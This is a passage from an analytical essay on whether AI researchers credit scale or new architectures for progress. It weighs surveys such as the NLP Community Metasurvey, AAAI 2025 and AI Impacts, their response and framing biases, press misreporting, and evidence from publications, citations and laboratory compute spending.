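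Respondents' predictions about linguistic structure and inductive biases were closer to men's answers than to women's. Women were much more likely to think that linguistic structure was necessary (65% against 42% of men). Respondents may have been picturing a man when they imagined the typical researcher. The 5% who said they were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

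Respondents may have predicted the field's views correctly, and the survey may have under-represented enthusiasts for scaling because they were too busy or too uninterested to take part. But even if respondents overestimated support for scaling, their predictions could have influenced their own answers. The team thinks it reasonable to treat responses as something between sincere belief and signalling, since people may answer according to where they think they stand relative to received wisdom. A researcher who thinks half her colleagues are scaling maximalists has a reason to tick "too much focus on scale" that she wouldn't have if she knew the figure was 17%.

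### The AAAI survey

The second survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that covers all of AI, not only machine learning. Francesca Rossi of IBM, its president at the time, picked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the state of AI research, with a chapter on each of 17 topics. They worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The society also polled its community on the same topics and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). Among respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

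In the chapter on AGI, 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The chapter presents this as doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes this figure alongside the much less noticed finding that 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. AGI was not the main goal for most respondents, so their doubt that scaling would reach it does not mean they thought scaling was useless.

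The 76% probably doesn't refer to all 475 people. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and many skipped most of them. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). For *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype chaired by Rodney Brooks of MIT, the share was 36%. If a similar proportion answered on AGI, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Respondents were also self-selected, which the chapters on embodiment and hype both list as a caveat to their own results. People with strong doubts about AGI may have been especially keen to answer.

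Respondents' views on which methods AI needs are consistent with the AGI result. When asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% said at least half. Symbolic AI works with explicit facts and logical rules instead of learned numbers, so these respondents expected something more radical than a better neural network. It is unclear what "half" means here, since there is no natural unit for measuring how much of a system is symbolic, but the answers suggest that many respondents imagined a hybrid. In addition, 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important.

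The people who answered the reasoning questions do not appear to have been mostly committed defenders of traditional logic. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results. The questions may still have attracted some career logicians, as 79% of those who answered said the topic was relevant to their own research.

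Of those who answered, 74% agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research, and 87% wanted the research community to educate the public, including the press and investors, about the diversity of AI techniques. Like the 72% in the NLP survey, these respondents wanted the field to spread its effort more widely, but their answers don't show which neglected approaches would succeed.

### How the press reported it

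News outlets reported the AGI result widely, and some changed its wording. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* correctly refers to current AI approaches in its text but to language models in its headline. TechSpot changed "scaling up current AI approaches" to adding more computing power and data to current AI models. It also attributed the 76% to a survey of 475 researchers without mentioning that the questions were optional, and described a "growing skepticism", which a single survey can't show. Fortune (2025) kept close to AAAI's wording but presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up large language models would not lead to human-level AI.

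The switch to language models is less of an error than it looks, because large language models are one of the current approaches. Anyone who thinks that scaling up all current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI should think the same of scaling up language models alone. So the survey does support LeCun's negative claim as a majority view among respondents, and the share who doubted language models in particular may well have been higher than 76%. But the rewording omits that respondents also doubted everything else then in use, including reinforcement learning and systems that combine several methods. A reader of The Decoder's headline could easily conclude that researchers thought some other existing approach would do better.

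Other headlines went further than the data. Landymore's article for Futurism, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, quoted the survey's wording accurately, but its headline ended with "Into a Dead End". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which merges the report's 24 authors with the people who filled in the questionnaire. Calling scaling a dead end implies that it has to be abandoned, whereas respondents had said only that it was unlikely to be enough to reach AGI. Someone who thinks AGI will need today's methods at a much larger scale plus one further idea belongs among the 76%, and may consider the billions well spent.

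### What the 76% means for architecture

Like the earlier surveys' answers about algorithms, the 76% is an upper limit on the share who thought a fundamentally new architecture was needed. The true share could be far lower, because people with quite different ideas about what is missing could have given the same answer.

The report contains several candidates for the missing ingredient. Three-quarters of those who answered on embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. According to the chapter on that topic, a system that only watches the world through text or video can't learn how to act in it. If so, what's missing is experience, which the same architecture might be able to learn from. The chapter also suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for human-level embodied agents. The chapter on reasoning leaves open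 whether AGI will need breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

"Current AI approaches" can also include substantial architectural changes. Olmo Hybrid has a new architecture, but it still learns by predicting the next token, and many researchers would call it a current approach. A respondent who expected steady improvements of that kind, combined with more compute, to lead to AGI might have answered "likely". They would then count as a believer in scaling, even though they also expected a lot from architecture.

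The two surveys can't show whether doubt about scaling fell between 2022, when the NLP figure was 83%, and 2025, when the AAAI figure was 76%. The NLP statement was about practical language problems and was limited to this century, while the AAAI question was about AGI. The respondents also came from different communities, and the AAAI figure includes only people who chose to answer about AGI. In both surveys, large majorities of mostly academic researchers thought existing methods would need some addition.

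### Later evidence

More recent publications have added discussion without repeating either question. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) comes from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that promotes computing research. It drew on roundtables with AI researchers in February and March 2025, but the CCC states that the ideas in it are those of its authors, not of the people they consulted. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a video in which three members of the AAAI panel, Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, discuss AGI again. A conversation between three people who helped to write the panel's report does not show how opinion in the field has changed.

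Surveys can also be older than their publication dates suggest. O'Donovan and colleagues published theirs in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, before the AAAI panel had finished its work. Their final dataset has 4,260 responses, far more than the NLP or AAAI survey, but its subject was the risks and benefits of AI.

The closest later question seems to be one from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has surveyed a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts since summer 2025. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the panel's eighth round, covers the factors that will enable or block AGI. Asking about separate factors could in principle distinguish a missing architecture from a shortage of compute or data, which AAAI's question could not. But the institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually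 good record of predicting events, and not all of its experts are AI researchers. Comparing the answers with the 76% would require separate figures for AI researchers.

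## How far the surveys can be trusted

All the surveys so far got responses from only a small minority of the people they were about. The NLP Community Metasurvey's results cover about 5% of active language researchers, and CSET got complete responses from little more than 1% of the people on its lists. Even with better samples, answers would still depend on the wording of the questions and on respondents' interests, and many respondents would still have formed their views from the same few papers.

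### People who did not answer

Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* covers 327 of 6,323 eligible authors, or 5.2%, and 17% of those respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough. Respondents who agreed therefore make up about 0.9% of all eligible authors. Because the views of the other 94.8% are unknown, the true share who agree could be anywhere from about 0.9%, if none of the nonrespondents agree, to 95.7%, if they all do.

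A larger number of respondents makes a survey more reliable only if they are also a larger share of the population. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses in 2023, a response rate of 15%. Because the views of the other 85% are unknown, a result of 50% in that survey could mean that anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% of the people invited held that view.

These extremes are very unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how uneven participation must have been to produce a misleading result. If people who doubted scaling were k times as likely to take part as people who believed in it, the odds of agreement in the whole field are k times the observed odds of 17 to 83.

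| How many times as likely doubters were to respond | Share of the whole field that agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 17% |
| 1.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 4.9 | 50% |

For scaling to have had majority support, doubters must have been almost five times as likely to respond.

AI Impacts has the best evidence on how uneven participation usually is. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents to its 2023 survey and 589 non-respondents. Industry staff were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. These differences are roughly 1.5- to 1.6-fold, far smaller than fivefold.

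Uneven participation also distorts the results only if the groups disagree. In the survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run effects from AI that outperforms people at every task. The figure was 59.0% for authors with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% for those with at least 10,000, so a shortage of highly cited researchers can hardly have changed the overall result. The figure was lower, 48.0%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

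None of this directly tests opinions about architecture or scale. The comparison also left out how much compute people use, the trait CSET found to be associated with crediting compute for progress. AI Impacts had an advantage over the NLP survey because it wrote to each author individually and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The NLP team advertised widely, and 37% of its respondents heard about the survey through Twitter. Its instructions said the survey was about opinions on publicly discussed issues, which probably appealed most to people with strong opinions.

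Critics think a 15% response rate is too low whatever the comparisons show. In the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results, one reader pointed out that the medical journals JAMA and the BMJ ask for response rates above 60% and 65%. She expected researchers who weren't worried about AI to have ignored the invitation. Another commenter replied that the measured groups differed by a factor of about 1.5 at most, so a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. With the same margin, the NLP survey's 17% would be between 12% and 24%.

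Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, answered the critics in October 2025. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It adds that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the questions. Grace's best argument is that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5% risk of human extinction or something similar. Those respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because of an interest in the subject. A similar check on answers about scaling would compare respondents who follow that debate with those who don't.

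Grace accepts that some bias must remain and suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see whether the results change. Payment seems to help, since a paid pilot group in 2023 responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one. But an organiser said in the earlier exchange that the team had once tried $100 and, if anything, fewer people responded.

A survey with a low response rate can still be useful. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its panel of randomly selected US adults, counting everyone who refused to join or later dropped out. Pollsters can use census figures to correct a sample of the general public, but there is no census of AI researchers, so surveys of them depend more on who replies.

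### Who the samples leave out

Reweighting can correct for a survey having too many or too few people from one group. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics and 58% of industry researchers agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field. The reported total was 74%, with more than three academics for every industry respondent. Weighting the two groups equally would give 70%. Even a sample of only industry researchers would give 58%, so a majority would agree whatever the mix.

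The paper doesn't compare industry respondents with the rest on whether scaling will be enough, but its correlations limit how large the difference can be. It lists the ten strongest links between personal details and opinions, the weakest of which has a correlation of 0.19. The link between working in industry and belief in scaling is not on the list, so it should be no stronger than that. If both are treated as yes-or-no answers, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 30% of industry respondents agreed, against 13% of the rest. The same conversion gives a gap of 26 points on the question about private firms, close to the actual 24. A sample split equally between industry and other respondents would therefore raise overall agreement from 17% to about 22% at most.

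Nationality may also have skewed the results. Americans made up 58% of the NLP survey's respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while people from the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. In the survey, 61% of Americans but only 31% of Europeans thought that a model trained on text could understand language. Respondents who thought so also tended to be more optimistic about scale. The overrepresentation of Americans may therefore have made the results more favorable to scaling, while the overrepresentation of academics probably had the opposite effect.

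Reweighting cannot add people a survey left out. The NLP survey's results and AI Impacts' mailing list include only people who publish in academic venues, and 62% of the NLP survey's industry respondents described their jobs as publication-oriented. Neither survey could have included an engineer who trains a company's largest models but publishes nothing. Giving more weight to industry researchers who do publish helps only if their views are similar to those of engineers who don't.

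The Forecasting Research Institute instead chose the experts on its panel for their standing. Even so, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that of well over 300 experts, 76 were from industry, and only 20 of those were from five leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). The institute compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with each other and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that industry staff as a whole do not forecast very differently from the other groups, but 20 people are too few to show whether those at the leading companies do.

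If the missing staff made up a tenth of the field and all of them believed that scaling will be enough, the 17% would rise to about 25%, still a clear minority. But they have seen results from large training runs that nobody else has seen, so anyone who wants the best-informed opinion would probably rather hear from them than from the rest of the field, and the surveys contain almost no information about their views.

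### Two ways of asking the same thing

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. AI Impacts can measure these effects because it randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question.

The 2023 survey asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another group the same question about every *occupation*, and that forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second milestone should come soon after the first, not 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

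Grace and colleagues don't know why people asked about occupations gave later dates than people asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the people asked about occupations gave dates for four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had to think of an occupation that machines would take over especially late. These examples of difficult work may have made complete automation seem further away.

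The answer format also affected the results. For the question about tasks, half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The median wait was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. This gap is larger than the much-reported 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change is still meaningful, because the team used both formats in both years, but neither survey's date is a reliable guide to when researchers expect such machines.

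Grace and colleagues report only one wording for their question about the causes of progress, so the size of any framing effect is unknown. It could easily be large, because respondents had to imagine a decade with half as much of something, which is at least as unfamiliar as imagining the automation of all work. CSET's simpler rating scale could alone explain why its respondents placed algorithms differently.

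### When a prediction about a panel became a probability

Even a clear question can mislead if the answers are misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" AI progress over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of events. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In late 2025 the institute announced that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, although the panellists had not given a probability.

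titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows with worked examples that a panellist's forecast of the vote can differ greatly from the probability she gives the outcome itself. A panellist might believe that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She would then forecast a vote of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, a panellist who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The forecast and the probability match only if she expects the whole panel to judge correctly.

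Panellists may not have answered the question they were asked. With its descriptions of the three scenarios, it ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The institute corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the format by arguing that a vote can be checked in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". titotal agreed that checkable questions are valuable but wanted the institute to ask for the experts' own probabilities as well, and stressed that the mistake affected one question out of 18.

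In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that more than half of panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. This figure is a probability, but it applies to the panel's vote rather than to whether AGI will exist.

The NLP survey's 47% figure is easy to misread in the same way. It is a prediction of support for scaling, and actual support was 30 points lower.

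### Credit for one's own work

Researchers supply ideas, so they have a reason to believe that ideas drive progress, as CSET warned about its own respondents.

AI Impacts' results on the causes of past progress suggest that researchers were not flattering themselves, since researcher effort came at or near the bottom in both years. Other answers look more self-regarding. Respondents expected AI researchers to be harder to automate than truck drivers, retail salespeople or surgeons, and when asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematical work more often than any other category. Both sets of answers could be sincere, since a job can be hard to automate without having contributed most to past progress.

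Selection may affect the results more than vanity does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Few people spend a career on AI if they expect it to stall. This selection would make respondents more hopeful about progress in general, but it does not clearly favour either architecture or scale.

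Company staff have reasons to favour either scale or architecture, so their incentives are not simply the reverse of academics'. They may lean towards scale because their employers spend heavily on chips and many of them own shares whose value depends on that spending paying off. But a company that wants to look better than rivals with the same chips has a reason to praise its own secret methods, and staff at a smaller company may prefer to believe that a clever design can make up for a small budget.

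In the NLP survey, industry researchers were less worried than academics about the power of private firms, and fewer of them wanted more insight from neighbouring fields (68% against 85%). Self-interest would explain both differences, but so would different experience, or people choosing employers who share their views. Academics have interests too, because they compete with companies for attention and staff. Without a way to separate these causes, it seems wrong to adjust either group's answers by a fixed amount for bias.

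### Why hundreds of experts may count as ten

Suppose a survey had none of these faults and found that most researchers agreed. The classic argument for trusting the majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and the votes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

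If each voter is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the majority among 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, among 101 voters about 98%, and among 327, the number in the NLP survey, more than 99.9%. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority among 327 is almost certain to be wrong.

Voters are independent if, given the correct answer, one voter being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. In the NLP survey, doubters outnumbered believers by roughly 200. If the voters were independent and p = 0.6, each extra vote would multiply the odds in favour of the majority by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a lead of 200 would make the doubters right by odds of more than 10³⁵ to 1. No opinion poll about the future of a technology can justify that much confidence.

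Respondents' opinions are not independent, because researchers take the same courses, attend the same conferences and read the same few papers. Most of what respondents knew about very large models in 2022 came from publications by a handful of companies. If those publications were misleading, hundreds of respondents made the same mistake.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the effect. When the errors of any two respondents have an average correlation of r, the average of n answers is about as informative as this many independent ones:

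n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between respondents' errors, r, is only 0.1, the 327 respondents provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents would also be equivalent to about ten, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many people take part. Nobody has measured r for questions about scaling, and it may well be higher than 0.1. A large sample is still useful for finding out what researchers believe, but it adds little evidence that they are right.

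The theorem also assumes that voters do better than chance, which is hard to establish for forecasts of this kind. Researchers know a lot about current systems, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that they have no track record on AGI. Agreement is most convincing when people rely on different evidence, such as an engineer who has trained large models and a linguist who has studied where they fail. Written reasons could help show how much the evidence differs within a panel, and *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports 1.7 million words of them from the first three rounds of forecasts.

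### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a voting rule in 2017 for cases where the majority may be wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to get it wrong. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a large vote for "yes", so "no" gets more votes than predicted, and the rule selects it even if it loses the vote.

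NLP respondents predicted, on average, that 47% of them would agree that scaling will be enough, but 17% did. "Disagree" therefore received 83%, 30 points more than the predicted 53%, so the "surprisingly popular" rule selects it.

In this case the rule only confirms the majority, and it might have done so however little respondents knew. If they had all guessed at random among the five ranges, the average prediction would have been 50%, and any answer with more than half the votes would have been "surprisingly popular". The ranges can also make the rule wrongly overturn the majority. If every respondent had correctly chosen 0–20%, which the team counted as 10%, the rule would have picked "agree" because its actual share, 17%, was higher than the predicted 10%.

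The rule's main assumption is harder to defend here. It is that people start from a shared picture of the world, receive different evidence, and reason correctly about what others with different evidence would say. The people who know about Harrisburg can do this because they understand exactly why others go wrong. But a language researcher who overestimated support for scaling may only have been repeating the publicity around large models, in which case the rule would favor whichever view had received less publicity.

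The survey's other statements give some reason to suspect this. Respondents underestimated support for every sceptical position on scale, so the rule yields the sceptical answer each time. It yields "agree" even where the vote was tied at 50%, on the claim that explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems. The success since then of models without such representations makes that answer look doubtful, though it doesn't refute a claim about *some* problems. The rule also assumes that a correct answer exists, and nobody can yet check a statement about every important problem this century.

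### A better question

A better survey would draw on two lists, one of published researchers and one of technical staff at the companies that train the largest models, whether or not they publish. The organizers would write to everyone individually without revealing the topic. They would then choose a few hundred nonrespondents at random, pursue them with phone calls and higher payments, and compare their answers with those of the initial respondents. They would also record where respondents work and the largest training run each has worked on, and publish the results for each group.

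The question itself should name architecture and use a unit that applies equally to every factor. The compute-equivalent gain is suitable:

> Imagine that developers today could use only the architectures known at the end of 2022, but all of today's data and other training methods. By what factor would they have to increase training compute to match today's best models on this test?

Respondents would see the name of the test, then answer the same question with data held at its 2022 level, and then with other training methods held at theirs. The survey would give them the actual growth in training compute since 2022 so that they could compare each factor with it. The instructions would have to settle borderline cases in advance, for example by counting mixture-of-experts designs as architecture, document filtering as data and reinforcement learning as a training method. The survey could also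 ask for the probability that new architectures will contribute a larger factor than extra compute over the next three years.

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, should get a second format in which they divide 100 points between the factors. If the factors rank differently in the two formats, the survey has not found a stable opinion. Respondents should give their own answer first, then predict their colleagues' median answer as a single number. The survey should report answers and predictions under separate headings so that readers don't confuse them.

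A laboratory can check some survey answers by training a 2022 architecture and a current one on the same data and measuring the factor by which they differ, as the Allen Institute for AI did when it compared its hybrid model with the original. Such tests are affordable only for models much smaller than the largest, so surveys should ask for one answer about a training run of 10²² operations and another about the largest runs of the day. Researchers could then score the first answer within months and use the result to judge how much to trust the second.

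## What researchers publish, cite and spend computing power on

Papers, citations and spending provide evidence of researchers' views that doesn't depend on surveys, and a company that spends billions of dollars renting chips has more at stake than someone answering a questionnaire. But people also publish, cite and buy for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. Allowing for that, the evidence suggests that the leading companies value both scale and new methods. It is much less informative about academics, few of whom can afford to test either at full size.

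### What the papers are about

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, compared computer-vision research with Sutton's essay. They sampled about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, and had three language models score each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions. These included how far a method learns from data instead of relying on human engineering, and how well it would improve with more computation. Average scores on those two questions rose, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for the use of search, which Sutton recommends alongside learning, did not rise similarly.

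These scores don't separate architecture from scale. The study's worked example, the abstract of the original transformer paper, got 9 out of 10 for scalability, so a paper can score highly because it presents a new architecture that makes good use of hardware. The trend is decent evidence that vision researchers gave up hand-built features, as Sutton wanted, but not that they lost interest in architecture. Authors may also have learned to describe their work in more fashionable terms, and no human experts checked the scores.

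Yousefi and Collins also report that papers closer to Sutton's principles tended to receive more citations, and that this link grew stronger over time, but their figures look more like a temporary peak. The total score accounted for 17% of the variation in (log-transformed) citations among papers from 2015, about 13% for 2016 and 2017, no more than about 9% for any later year, and almost nothing for 2021. Perhaps nearly every paper used deep learning by then, which would leave fewer differences between papers that could affect their citations.

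Other researchers have studied whether the field has narrowed. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) identified the AI papers among 1.84 million preprints and used software to sort their abstracts into several hundred topics, based on which words tend to occur together. They then calculated three measures of diversity, based on how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from each other. On two of the measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on all three.

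Companies concentrated on deep learning and the hardware for it. This narrower range of topics doesn't imply less interest in architecture, because one of the topics they favoured was recurrent networks, a family of architectures. Researchers who agree on deep learning can still disagree about which networks to use and how large to make them.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compares the wording of papers and finds that those at NeurIPS and ICML became more similar to those at ICLR, a conference devoted largely to deep learning, while other machine-learning research became less similar. AI Impacts drew its 2022 survey sample from NeurIPS and ICML, so its respondents came from the part of the field that had moved furthest towards deep learning.

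In the most recent count, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. The number of papers with "language model" among their keywords stayed below 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025, nearly a fifth of that year's total.

Very few papers were labelled with a topic from either side of the architecture-or-scale debate. In 2025 there were 63 on scaling laws and 42 on state space models, an alternative to attention similar to the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid. Both counts had more than tripled in a year. They probably understate interest in both subjects, because a paper that modifies a transformer may be labelled only "large language models". Khanbayov and Kurban list state space models among topics that may be about to surge, but when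 they tested their method on earlier years, only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to triple.

One of the largest shifts in their data was towards diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. The number of papers on them rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Diffusion is a way of training a network and generating output from it, and it works with more than one architecture, so this shift was towards neither a new architecture nor greater scale.

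Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, come closer to measuring how much work goes into methods. They had a language model classify about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). For 47.4% of the papers, the main contribution was an algorithm, a category that covers new architectures, optimisation methods and ways of training. Another 31.7% were empirical studies, including studies of scaling laws.

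Architecture is probably a small part of that 47.4%. Only 13.3% of the papers were about pretraining, the stage where a new language-model architecture normally has to be tested. Even if every one of those papers proposed an algorithm, about seven in ten of the algorithm papers must have dealt with a later stage, such as adapting a finished model or running it. Some of these may still change the architecture, for instance to reduce the computation attention requires, but most "algorithm" research on large models seems to start from a network somebody else designed and trained.

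### Citations and awards

Citations strongly favor architecture, though they don't measure what caused progress. The paper on residual networks is the most-cited scientific paper of this century in any field, according to a *Nature* analysis that Victoria Bela reported for the *South China Morning Post*. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. The transformer paper also ranks very high. The paper on AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ranks eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

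However, authors cite the components they use, whether or not those components caused most of the gain. Residual connections are now in nearly every large network, including transformers, so a paper whose results come entirely from better data may still cite the residual network paper. Someone who gets better results by using ten times as many chips has no founding paper to cite. Citation counts therefore favour architecture over scale. The cited papers can also be hard to assign to one side. Yousefi and Collins attribute AlexNet's success to a large labelled dataset, graphics chips and advances in convolutional networks.

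Researchers can also credit the wrong component for years. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers at first credited its large gains to its training objective, but controlled experiments later showed that they had given the objective too much credit. The same could easily happen with an architecture, since developers often change the design, the data and the amount of compute at once.

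Conferences give test-of-time awards to papers about ten years old. In 2025, ICLR gave its award to the paper that introduced Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and the runner-up was the translation paper that introduced attention. ICML chose the paper that introduced batch normalization, an operation that keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. All three papers introduced methods, but committees can only choose among papers, and the 2020 work on scaling laws will not be eligible until about 2030.

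### What companies put into their largest models

Adoption is stronger evidence than citation, because a company that builds a component into an expensive training run loses money if the component doesn't work. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) recorded which published innovations were used in each of the ten language models with the most training compute, among those with public documentation by June 2023. They left out GPT-4 because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about it.

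Of the 26 innovations on their list, half concern architecture, two are scaling laws, and the other eleven are methods of training or prompting. Most of the architectural ones are variations on the transformer, and four are different ways of encoding the position of each token. Innovations from Google (not counting DeepMind) account for 55 adoptions across the ten models, those from OpenAI for 19 and those from Meta for 13.

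Readers can learn little from the list about how much each innovation helped. It includes only ideas that at least one of the ten models adopted, so it omits failed ideas, and it leaves out ideas that came purely from universities, such as the Adam optimizer. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to be particularly cautious with this part of their results.

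A larger computing budget isn't an innovation either, so it can't appear on such a list. Yet the computing power used in Google's largest published training run grew about 10 million-fold over 11 years, and OpenAI's and Meta's grew about a million-fold in six years. These companies kept one basic architecture for years, scaling it up and adopting many small improvements to it. Their behaviour is consistent with believing in scale, but it hardly suggests they think scale makes better designs unnecessary.

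### How laboratories divide their compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much of three companies' research-and-development compute went into final training runs, the ones that produced released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
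| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they went public. The OpenAI figure is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the end of the year, and had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread part of the cost over.

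The cost of the final runs is also an estimate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of OpenAI's runs in that period, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The highest values give a cost of about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

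The rest of the money pays for trying out ideas at various sizes, generating synthetic training data, rehearsing the final run and training models that the company never releases. OpenAI spends roughly nine times as much on this work as on the final runs, which suggests that it expects to learn something from the experiments and doesn't think progress requires only a bigger run of a known recipe.

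A laboratory's experiments may have little to do with architecture, though. Many are meant to make scaling go smoothly. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, based their scaling law on many training runs that tested how to scale a familiar design. The companies' figures don't separate tests of new architectures from tests of data mixtures or learning schedules. The large experimental budgets are therefore evidence that laboratories value better methods, but the share spent on architecture is unknown.

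A company behind the frontier should be able to copy methods that already work and spend a larger share of its computing power on final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

OpenAI's more recent decisions are mixed evidence of its faith in scale. It had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That sum presumably includes running models for customers, so it reflects expected demand as well as any faith in larger training runs.

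### What academics can afford

Universities have almost stopped producing frontier AI models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. When Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024, the typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

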